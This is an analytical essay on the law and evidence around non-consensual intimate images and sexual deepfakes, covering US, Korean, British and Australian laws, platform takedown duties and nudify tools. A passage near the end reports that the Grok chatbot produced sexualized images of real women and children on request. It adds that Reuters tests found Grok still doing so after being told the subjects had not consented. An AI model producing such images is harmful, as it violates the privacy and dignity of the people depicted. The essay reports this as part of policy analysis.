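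By October 2021 every state supreme court to consider such a law had upheld it, according to Franks. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, reported that four of its members' offices had successfully defended their states' laws. But in 2014 Texas's highest criminal court had struck down part of that state's older law. The US Supreme Court declined to review the Illinois case in October 2020, which left in place the ruling upholding that state's law but did not settle whether such laws are constitutional in the rest of the country.

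These rulings weaken the main legal argument for motive requirements. A legislature may still want one to avoid imprisoning a teenager for a thoughtless message. South Carolina compromises by setting a lower penalty for sharing without intent to harm.

### Can these laws encourage speech?

Citron and Penney (2019) argue in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* that laws against online abuse can encourage speech, though critics warn that fear of prosecution will make people say less. Victims of abuse often withdraw from the internet, and a law may persuade them to return by signaling that the public takes their side.

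Penney tested part of this idea in March 2015 with an online survey of 1,212 Americans. Respondents imagined that the government had passed tough civil and criminal penalties for posting material intended to harass or intimidate someone, then said how their own behavior would change. Women's answers leaned further toward "more likely" than men's for spending time online, sharing content they had made and contributing to social networks. The difference was not statistically significant for speaking about certain topics.

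The survey asked about a harassment law, not one on intimate images. Citron and Penney extend the result to sexual privacy only by analogy and call for further research on that step. The survey also recorded predictions, and people are poor at forecasting how a law would affect them. The differences between women and men were small, between 0.12 and 0.15 on what appears to be a five-point scale. Women could have expected to cut back less than men, rather than to do more than before.

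The answers from the whole sample are less encouraging than Citron and Penney suggest. They emphasize that 62% of people said the law would have no effect on their speaking about certain topics or would make them more likely to do so, and that 56% said the same about contributing to social networks. Unless many people skipped the questions, about 38% expected to speak less about those topics and about 44% to contribute less, which is a substantial chilling effect, at least in what people predicted. However, the harassment law that respondents imagined was much broader than a ban on sharing nude images, so such a ban may not have the same benefit or chilling effect.

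If intimate-image laws make people feel safer, counts of incidents won't capture this benefit and could even make the laws look like failures. Citron and Penney expect that legal protection would make people more willing to share intimate images with partners. Suppose people in a state send 1,000 intimate images a year and recipients pass on 5% of them without consent, for a total of 50 violations. After a law passes, people trust their partners more and send 1,400 images, and recipients pass on 4%, for a total of 56. The risk that any one image is passed on has fallen by a fifth, but the number of violations has risen by 12%. To distinguish this result from that of a law that did nothing, a survey would have to ask how many people send intimate images, as well as how many have had one shared without consent.

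## The first deepfake laws

Most early laws on intimate images assumed that the image was real. Sexual deepfakes appeared on Reddit in late 2017, and by January 2018 another user had built an app that made them automatically (Rosen 2025, *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence*). In one New York case, a man turned the social media photos of eleven women from his high school into sexual images and posted them on porn sites with the women's names, phone numbers and addresses. New York did not yet ban such images, so he got only six months in jail in 2023, and he was jailed only because one picture showed a minor.

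### Four laws from 2019

Virginia, Texas and California passed the first American deepfake laws in 2019, as LexisNexis' *Deepfakes Emerging Issue in State Legislatures* describes. Two of the four laws concern sexual images, and the other two concern elections.

| Law | Subject | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2678 | Sexual images | Maliciously sharing or selling a fabricated nude image in order to coerce, harass or intimidate | Up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine |
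| California AB 602 | Sexual images | Sexual deepfakes made or shared without consent | The victim can sue for money and a court order |
| Texas SB 751 | Elections | Deepfake videos within 30 days of an election, meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | Criminal penalties |
| California AB 730 | Elections | Deceptive recordings of a candidate within 60 days of an election | The candidate can sue |

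Virginia's revenge-porn law began to cover deepfakes on 1 July 2019, The Next Web (2019) reported. The law kept its requirement of a motive to coerce, harass or intimidate. Law360's *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes* (2019) warned that victims might struggle to prove that motive. It is harder to prove with deepfakes, because many of the people who make them have never met the woman shown and want money or attention. Under California's law on sexual images, the victim must find the culprit and pay a lawyer.

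Hawaii and Georgia followed in 2021, and many more states acted from 2023, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*. By 2025, 21 states restricted the distribution of sexual deepfakes. Yet Rosen found no public court filings that relied on the deepfake parts of these laws, so an offender who checked the record would have had little reason to worry. Rosen suggests that many of the laws were too new, that celebrities preferred to settle privately, and that other victims wanted to stay anonymous or could not afford to sue.

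State authorities have since become more active. In September 2026, Florida police arrested a man on eight charges, including stalking and creating and promoting altered sexual images (Dorsainvil 2026, *Vero Beach man arrested for using AI*). The same month, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites that held fabricated sexual images of about 1,200 people, mostly celebrities and public figures (Cole 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). The district attorney cited New York's 2023 law and said the office could act against any site accessible from Manhattan.

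The state laws are hard to evaluate because a website shows the same pictures in all fifty states. Seizing a site in New York also reduces what people see in states without a law, so comparing them with states that have one would miss most of the benefit. Counting new victims by state would avoid this problem, but it would take surveys as large as those needed for real images.

### Election laws in court

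California went further on elections in 2024, after the YouTuber Christopher Kohls posted a parody Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an imitation of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video, and his post drew more than 100 million views, according to the court's first order in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such manipulation should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills about it.

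California's AB 2839 banned deceptive altered content in political advertisements within 120 days of an election unless a label identified it as manipulated. Judge John Mendez blocked the law on 2 October 2024, about two weeks after the governor signed it. Other California rules stayed in force, including one that requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). The Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) reported that Mendez struck down AB 2839 in August 2025, writing that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker".

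The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck it down the same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Legal Newsline reported that he based the ruling on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

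State supreme courts have been much more willing to uphold laws on intimate images, which they treat as protecting privacy. A fake video of a politician may be a lie, but it may also be satire, and the First Amendment protects criticism of politicians more strongly than almost any other speech. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, was one of the challengers to AB 2839 (Lyons 2025, *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*).

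California's AB 2839 was in force too briefly for any count of election deepfakes to show whether it worked. Texas's law has been in force since September 2019, but deepfakes were so new then that there were almost none to count from before it. People outside Texas can also send videos to Texan voters as easily as locals can. So neither law's effect has been measured, and it is unknown whether either discouraged anyone.

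### South Korea and Britain

South Korea criminalized sexual deepfakes in June 2020. According to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024), the offence at first covered only material made "for the purpose of dissemination", so a person who kept the images private could avoid prosecution. In 2023 the arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48%, far below the rate for other digital sex crimes. An analysis by the broadcaster MBC found that about half of defendants received suspended sentences.

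In August 2024 the discovery of Telegram chat rooms where members traded deepfakes of women they knew caused a national scandal in South Korea. Police began a crackdown on 28 August, and the legislature changed the law within weeks. Since 16 October 2024, making a sexual deepfake has been a crime even without any plan to share it, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Possessing, buying or watching one can bring up to three years.

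Britain also extended its laws from sharing intimate images to making them. The 2015 sharing offence in England and Wales excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. Since 31 January 2024, the law there has covered sharing any image that appears to show a person in an intimate state. Scotland's 2017 law already covered altered images. A 2025 Act made it an offence in England and Wales, from early 2026, to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to. The sharing offences treat real and fabricated images alike, so prosecution counts would not show how many cases involved deepfakes.

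### More crime or more policing in South Korea?

South Korean police publish unusually detailed figures, but they are scattered across announcements. The table gives them all as daily rates. The 2023 and 2024–25 rates are annual totals divided by 365.

| Period | Reported deepfake cases a day | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | The 2020 law |
| January to 27 August 2024 | 1.85 | The 2020 law |
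| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | 12.66 | The crackdown begins |
| One week in late October 2024 | 2.86 | The amended law has just taken effect |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4.3 | The amended law, with the crackdown continuing |

The 2023 total of 180 cases comes from Michigan Public (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* gives the rates just before and after the crackdown began. The October figure comes from The Korea Times (2024), and the figure of 1,553 cases for the last year comes from The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025).

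The increase in early 2024 probably reflects more crime, because reports nearly quadrupled before the scandal, the crackdown or the new law could have prompted anyone to come forward. Separately, the government's media watchdog received nearly 6,500 requests to deal with sexual deepfakes between January and July, four times as many as a year earlier, though some may have come from victims who had only just learned that the watchdog could help.

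Reports rose sevenfold within a few weeks in September, much too fast to reflect a change in offending. People who had recently discovered old images of themselves, or feared that images of them were in the chat rooms, went to the police at the same time.

Reports fell from 17.57 a day in the second week of September to 2.86 in late October as a backlog cleared. The drop is weak evidence of deterrence, because the amended law had taken effect only two days before the October count began. That October week was also unusually quiet. Police received 649 reports between the start of the crackdown and late November, judging by the totals in The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Without the first month, the average was about 4.4 a day, almost the same as in the following year and more than twice the level before the surge.

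Part of that higher level comes from the law itself, which made possessing or watching a deepfake an offence. Part comes from the police, who arrested 267 people between January and August 2024 and 963 in the next seven months, according to Seol's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. Arrests therefore rose from about 1.1 a day to 4.5. If criminologists are right about deterrence, this rise should matter more than the longer maximum sentence, particularly as police formally detained only 59 of the 963.

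Teenagers made up 463 of the 573 people arrested between January and November 2024, or 81%. Ninety-four of those arrested were aged 10 to 13, too young for criminal punishment. In the first eight months of 2025, according to The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025), police accused 556 teenagers, more than in all of 2024, but the teenage share fell to 59.4% because police caught more adults. The figures imply about 380 adult suspects in that period, compared with 110 in the first eleven months of 2024.

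None of this shows how many deepfakes people made after October 2024. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reported that officials at a forum in August 2026 thought enforcement was falling behind, and blamed overseas platforms and easy AI tools. Police had sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign services. The officials were complaining about how hard it is to remove images and punish offenders, which is not evidence that the number of victims was still growing.

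### The federal crime

The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025. A year later, platforms had to start removing images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. A forgery is an intimate image that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or that harm resulted, and that the image is not a matter of public concern.

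The words "or that harm resulted" in the federal Act avoid the problem of proving intent under Virginia's law. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague to amuse his friends commits the federal crime if she suffers psychological, financial or reputational harm, whatever he intended. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish, which New York's law did not, as Rosen notes.

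The federal Act does not ban making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it, which is illegal in South Korea. It also does not ban publishing one that shows no nudity or sex. Cole describes the spread on X of slightly altered photos that put women in more revealing clothes or change their bodies. The law may have led some people who once posted explicit fakes to switch to these, which are legal and less harmful, but nobody has measured how many did.

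James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He had harassed at least six women with real and fabricated nude images and used AI to make sexual images of local boys. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years (404 Media, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Only one of the four counts was under the Act, and it carried at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years came from older laws on stalking and child abuse material.

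Strahler's case also offers little evidence of deterrence, because a new federal offence was unlikely to stop someone who had continued after an arrest. Local police had already arrested him over the first woman's complaint, and a court had ordered him to stay away from her. According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, he started again about three months later and carried on after the police warned him a second time.

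By July 2026 prosecutors had charged two other people under the Act. Both men were accused of posting albums of deepfakes after it became law, and one of them of posting about 360 albums showing some 90 women, according to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Neither has been convicted. Three defendants in 14 months is very few compared with the more than 12,000 people who have contributed to one forum's deepfake section, though many of them probably live abroad.

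Closing a website affects far more images than a prosecution does. In June 2026 federal agents made the first such seizure under the Act, taking CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which held hundreds of thousands of fabricated sexual images. Italian police had warned of the sites, and American investigators used the Budapest Convention to pass evidence to France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. As with the booter sites, the benefit depends on how quickly replacements appear, and no figures on that are available yet for these two sites.

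### What happened when MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was itself a replacement, opened in 2018 a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. The provider that cut off the site in May 2025 may have been reacting to the House vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, or to an investigation by CBC, *Der Spiegel* and Bellingcat into who ran the site.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked weekly posts on three other websites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, and 23 of those weeks came after the House vote. Their study is the most direct test of a deepfake law so far. Website A, whose real name they withhold, is a forum with a section for fakes and deepfakes of well-known adults. Website B is an older image-sharing site where users tag their own uploads. The third was a board on 4chan where people ask strangers to find or make sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts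 from that board, 86% were requests for a sexual deepfake, mostly of a private person such as a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

For each category, the researchers built a synthetic control from ordinary pornographic sections of the same website. They then ranked the category against those sections by how much the fit of each one's control worsened after the vote.

| Site and category | Weekly posts, compared with the control | Rank | p-value |
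|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The number of new contributors also rose, by 111 a week on Website A and 11 a week in Website B's AI category. The excess on Website A was about 17,000 posts, more than a fifth of all posts in that section during the study. These increases are real: in three of the five categories, deepfake activity rose more sharply relative to its control than activity in any ordinary section did. It is much harder to tell whether the bill or the closure caused them.

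Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think that regulatory pressure mostly moved activity from one platform to another, but MrDeepfakes may have had too few users to account for the increase on other sites. The researchers cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes over seven years. That is about 130 posts a week, less than a fifth of the excess on Website A alone. Website A also gained about 2,500 more new contributors than expected over the 23 weeks, which exceeds the 1,880 counted on MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes was probably busier than its average by 2025, and some viewers who had never posted may have begun posting elsewhere once it was gone. Even so, displacement seems to be a partial explanation at best.

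The timing on Website A doesn't fit either, because its deepfake section broke away from the control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the start of the test back to 16 March, the deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap hardly changed but the measure of the break grew from 79 to 635. Something seems to have changed in March, and the researchers suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one.

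Better software could also have raised the number of posts in the deepfake sections. It would not have affected the comparison sections, which held ordinary pornography, so the study's design would count the increase as an effect of the law. Alibaba, for example, had released a free video-generation model, Wan 2.1, in late February 2025, though nothing ties that model to Website A in particular. The results from Website B also fit this explanation. Posts grew in the "AI-generated" category, which can include pictures of people who don't exist, while the older "Fakes" category did not change significantly. Users may also have started choosing different tags.

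Better deepfake software could hide a law's success. In a hypothetical case, a forum has 1,000 deepfake posts a week. Better software would have raised that to 1,600, but a new law holds it to 1,400. The control, built from ordinary pornography, stays at 1,000. The study would show a rise of 400 posts after the law, although the law had prevented 200. A fairer comparison would be sexual AI images of invented adults, which use the same software but fall outside the Act.

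The 4chan result is the least reliable of the three increases. The site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote, so the test began while posting was still recovering. Posts on the request board and in the control rose together until about 19 May. The request board was below its control before the outage and overtook it afterwards, which could reflect the law, the outage or which users returned first.

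The study also ended before most of the Act could operate. Criminal penalties began three weeks after the vote, nobody had been convicted by September 2025, and platforms had no removal duty until May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that among users "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". They inferred this awareness from changes in posting and did not ask users what they knew.

The choice of websites limits the conclusion too. Website A appears to use infrastructure linked to Belize and, as far as the researchers know, ignores removal requests. The results don't capture the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes or the images that people stopped making on platforms that tightened their rules. The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not produce a large, immediate drop on websites like these three, but it doesn't measure the effect on the total number of deepfakes.

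### Victims and awareness

Only surveys can include people whose images never reach a public forum. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted to victimizing someone else with it. People in countries with laws specifically against it still reported both, which the researchers took as a sign that the laws don't deter enough.

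That inference is weak, because any law that didn't stop every offence would produce the same finding. The survey also has the same weaknesses as the surveys on real images, since it was run only once and found an average of only about 35 victims per country.

People's knowledge of a law affects how well it deters them, but there is even less evidence on this. In 2025, a year after the scandal, The Star reported that surveys in South Korea suggest many students don't realize how serious these crimes are. In New York, where sexual deepfakes have been illegal since 2023, the Manhattan district attorney said that victims might not know anyone could help them.

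## Legal duties on platforms and image-generating services

Criminal laws on deepfakes apply to the people who make or post them. Lawmakers have also begun to impose duties on the platforms that host intimate images and the services that generate them. Like phone companies, these platforms and services are gatekeepers that a regulator can identify and fine.

### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and any site that regularly publishes intimate images without consent. Email services, broadband providers and sites that mostly publish their own material are exempt.

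The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove a nude picture after the person shown, or someone she authorizes, sends a valid written request. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture, contact details, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies. Unlike a prosecutor, she doesn't have to show intent to harm or actual harm. The Federal Trade Commission says the duty also protects people without an account on the platform.

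The FTC enforces the duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation, the same maximum as for an unlawful email under CAN-SPAM. If it counted each of 100 pictures a platform failed to remove as a violation, the maximum would be $5.3 million. A victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the agency, but the Act gives her no new right to sue the platform.

The weakest part of the duty is probably the rule on copies. Platforms can find identical copies by hashing, which turns each image into a short fingerprint that software can compare with new uploads. This check can miss edited versions. AI tools can also make many different pictures of the same person, who would have to report each one.

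### The British and Australian schemes

Britain and Australia also put duties on platforms, but they give the regulator a different job.

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Online Safety Act 2023 | Online Safety Act 2021 |
| How removal starts | The victim sends the platform a request | The platform learns that it is hosting illegal content | The victim complains to the regulator, eSafety, which can order removal |
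| Time allowed | 48 hours | "Swiftly", with no fixed limit in the 2023 Act | Normally 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Civil penalties set by a court |

Ofcom, the British regulator, checks whether a platform has assessed its risks and has working systems for dealing with illegal content, rather than ruling on individual images. It can ask a court to block a site that refuses to comply. In February 2026 the British government said it would add a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images.

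In Australia, victims can get help from eSafety, whose officials know whom to contact and can order the platform, the company hosting the site or the person who posted the image to remove it. eSafety has put its success rate in getting such images removed at around 90%, but that figure covers only the cases it takes on. If one victim in ten complained, a 90% success rate would mean removal in 9% of all cases, and the number of new images could be rising at the same time.

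An order still works only if it reaches someone who has to obey it. A man who posted deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes ignored a removal notice while living abroad. In September 2025, after he returned to Australia, a court ordered him to pay A$343,500.

### The audit of X

An experiment on X in 2024, before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, provides the most direct evidence that a legal duty changes how a platform behaves. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to create a nude picture of each of five fictional women. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, then reported each of the 50 posts in the name of the woman shown.

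The researchers reported 25 pictures from five of the accounts through X's own form for non-consensual nudity. They reported 25 from the other five as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that shields platforms from copyright suits if they promptly remove material that owners report. X removed all the pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, after an average of 20.3 hours, and temporarily suspended the accounts. All the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity were still up three weeks later, and nothing happened to the accounts.

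X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so it probably treated them as one case, and the 50 posts can't be counted as independent tests. If X also made a single decision per woman on the nudity reports, those reports failed in five cases out of five. A reporting route that worked 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all five, so the audit can't show that X never acted on such reports. The evidence that the two routes differ is stronger. Even with only five cases on each, chance would produce five removals on one route and none on the other less than 1% of the time.

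The copyright and nudity reports differed in more than legal force. The researchers filed the copyright reports a week later, and made them longer because a short version had failed in a trial. The nudity form, unlike the copyright form, asked for official identification. The women were fictional, so a failed identity check is another possible reason X did not respond to the nudity reports.

The pictures all showed white women who looked to be in their twenties or thirties, and they averaged only eight views in three weeks. X might act faster on a picture that thousands of people see. The audit therefore supports only the claim that, on X in 2024, copyright reports got pictures removed and reports under the platform's own policy did not. It measured how long pictures stayed up, not how many people posted them. The new duty may also not work as well as copyright law, which platforms have had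 decades to learn to follow and which exposes them to potentially ruinous damages.

Copyright is also a poor remedy for most victims. The person who took a photo normally owns the copyright, so a woman can file a copyright complaint over a selfie but not over a picture her former partner took. X passes the complainant's name, street address and email address to the user who posted the image, who may be the person she is most afraid of.

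For the experiment, the researchers posted fake nudes publicly on X. They used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the women didn't resemble real people, and they did nothing to attract viewers. They chose X partly because it has no volunteer moderators who would have had to look at the pictures. Their university's review board classed the study as unregulated because it had no human subjects, which the researchers took as a sign that such boards can give little guidance on this kind of work. They acknowledge that AI models learn to make such pictures partly from images of people who never consented. They also filed 25 copyright claims outside the law's intended use, and justified this by noting that X receives more than 150,000 a year.

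### What platforms have done since May 2026

Most large platforms had a reporting form in time for the deadline. Indicator, a news site, checked 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's. X had added an option that names the Act. On five of the 16, Indicator found no form that people could use without logging in, although two of those companies said they would offer one from 19 May. A Cornell Tech student's review found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the forms down the search results, so victims may also have trouble finding them.

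Having a request form does not guarantee removal, as X's old nudity form showed. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit since the duty took effect, and no platform appears to have published how many requests it has received or how long removal takes. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that advocates were already worried about how little companies disclosed, and expected that it would take court cases to implement the law properly.

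The week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, TikTok and Apple, to remind them of the removal duty. On 20 May the agency sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It also opened a website for complaints, and in late September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged victims to use it. No lawsuit or fine over the removal duty appears to be on the public record. That could mean that platforms are complying, that investigations are still under way or that the agency has other priorities.

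Much of the abuse would continue even with perfect compliance. Many deepfakes circulate in private groups or disappearing messages that victims can't see, and some sites ignore removal requests. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the audit's lead author, who says victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when the images reappear on another site.

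### Will platforms remove too much?

Free-speech advocates expect platforms to remove many lawful images because a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a $53,088 penalty, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, called the Act a "weapon of mass censorship" but agreed that sharing intimate images without consent is a serious harm.

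A platform might think a removal request has only a 5% chance of being genuine. If the FTC punished every violation with the maximum fine, leaving the picture up would cost an average of about $2,650, and almost any company would delete it without checking further. If the FTC punished one violation in a thousand, the expected cost would be under $3, less than the cost of having someone read the request. Stronger enforcement therefore increases the pressure on platforms to help real victims, but also the pressure to remove too much.

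The TAKE IT DOWN Act also lacks some of the protections that copyright law gives people whose posts are removed. Under the DMCA, they can file a counter-notice to get a post restored, though the process is slow. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that the Act doesn't require platforms to offer appeals and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. The removal part of the Act also has no exemption for images of public concern, though the criminal part does.

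Pfefferkorn worries most about people who post consensual sexual images for a living, transgender people, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to go easier on platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

People do abuse copyright notices. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (April 2026) described how a false claim briefly removed a news article about a search-marketing firm. The audit of X also provides evidence of this risk, though it was testing something else. X accepted all 25 copyright claims from five invented women with randomly generated addresses, and a platform that removes images this readily will help impostors as well as real victims.

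Supporters can reply that the duty covers a narrow class of images, and that it protects mistaken removals only if the circumstances made it apparent that publication was unlawful. Platforms already ran similar systems for copyright and, in some cases, for intimate images. Pfefferkorn herself thinks the duty could do a lot of good, because victims live with the fear that anyone who looks them up will find the pictures. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* argues that platforms can make reporting easy while preserving consensual images.

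Pfefferkorn has asked platforms to publish figures that would help settle the dispute, including the number of requests, the share rejected as invalid, the average time to removal and the number of images later restored. So far there appears to be no published evidence of how often people abuse the new process. The lack of reported cases doesn't show that abuse is rare, because someone who loses a post to a false request may not learn who sent it.

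### Going after nudify tools

The removal duty applies to images published on a platform, but many nudify tools deliver the fake nude only to the customer, so the woman in the photo has nothing to find or report. The FTC told the 12 companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process, but added that this was not a formal finding. A company could probably meet that objection by adding a removal request form and still sell fake nudes.

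In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under laws that included California's ban on unfair business practices. The city said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them were offline or unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

It is unclear whether those closures reduced the use of such tools. Wired reported in July 2025 that 85 nudify sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The 16 sites in the lawsuit had received about 33 million visits a month a year earlier, but one person can make many visits. If each visitor came twice a month, the 85 sites would have had 37 million visits, about as many as the 16 sites alone had received. If each came once, the market would have shrunk by almost half. Neither figure covers apps or chat services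 such as Telegram, where customers could also have gone.

After a warning from eSafety, the Australian regulator, a British company that ran some of the most popular nudify sites blocked Australian visitors in November 2025. According to eSafety, the sites had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The block doesn't show whether those users gave up or moved to rival sites. Finding out would require counts of Australian visits to rival sites before and after the block.

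Platforms can also act against nudify apps by removing their ads. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 344,000 ads, apparently for such apps, between November 2025 and January 2026, or about 3,700 a day, and sent legal warnings to 46 companies. The total would rise if Meta got better at spotting the ads or if advertisers bought more of them, so it is weak evidence of how many people the ads reached.

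### Grok and the laws that followed

The largest known burst of sexualized images came from a mainstream chatbot. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of women and children to show them in bikinis or wearing less. CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* reported an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualized images within days. The estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images posted over 11 days. The New York Times estimated that there were about 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. The two estimates work out to roughly 270,000 and 200,000 images a day. Neither is a count of victims, because some of the images may have shown invented people or people who had agreed.

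Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing.

No comparable count exists for the weeks after those restrictions, so the size of any fall is unknown. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. It produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in one round and 29 of 43 in another. The restrictions therefore had gaps, but the tests did not measure how many people were still using those gaps. The restrictions came amid intense publicity and before any regulator had imposed a penalty, so it is also impossible to say how much the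 threat of legal action contributed.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have done little about many of these images even if the removal duty had been in force. Pfefferkorn notes that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie fall outside the Act's definition of an intimate image. Police have arrested several people under other laws for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them, and by July 2026 xAI was facing lawsuits from people who hold it responsible for such images, according to Techdirt.

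Minnesota went further by banning nudification technology from 1 August 2026. xAI sued three days before that date, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to block the law before it took effect, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, Techdirt reported. Mike Masnick, who runs the site, detests nudify apps but thinks the law is badly drafted, in part because it doesn't limit the ban to images made without consent. That objection is harder to answer for a ban on a tool, which affects every use of it, than for a law against publishing a particular picture.

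The European Union has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, through an amendment to its AI Act that also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Researchers could estimate that effect by comparing visits to nudify sites from the EU and from similar countries outside it, before and after the ban began. They would have to allow for Europeans who use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else.

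## Which features went with a measurable effect

The EU's ban on nudification apps is too new to have a measured result. Some decades-old laws have none either, because nobody counted the harm before they took effect. The table gives the best evidence for each law or enforcement action. "No effect found" means that researchers looked for a fall and did not detect one. "Not measured" means that no study has separated the law's effect from other changes at the time.

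| Law or action, and its target | Best harm measure | Best design | Result | Size | Duration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Call registry: sales calls | Calls that registered people remembered | Survey, no comparison group | Fall | About 80% | People still reported fewer calls in 2007 | Good on direction, poor on size |
| Action against car-warranty robocalls, 2022 | Warranty calls | Before-and-after counts by three companies | Fall | 80% to 99% | At least two months | Strong for these calls, none for robocalls in general |
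| Budapest Convention: computer crime | Denial-of-service victims | Difference-in-differences, 106 countries | Fall | At least 11.8% | Until the data end in 2008 | Moderate; displacement inflates the figure |
| Booter seizures, 2018 and 2022: websites selling attacks | Recorded attacks | Interrupted time series | Fall | 20% to 40% at most | 6 to 10 weeks | Moderate; Christmas explains part of it |
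| British warning adverts, 2017–18: booter customers | Recorded attacks | Comparison with the American trend | Growth stopped | Trend slope 4.8 lower than the American one | About six months, and a few more after | Weak to moderate; one country |
| CAN-SPAM Act: commercial email | Spam sent to bait addresses | Interrupted time series | No effect found | −12%, range −55% to +69% | First month only | Weak; only a huge fall would have shown |
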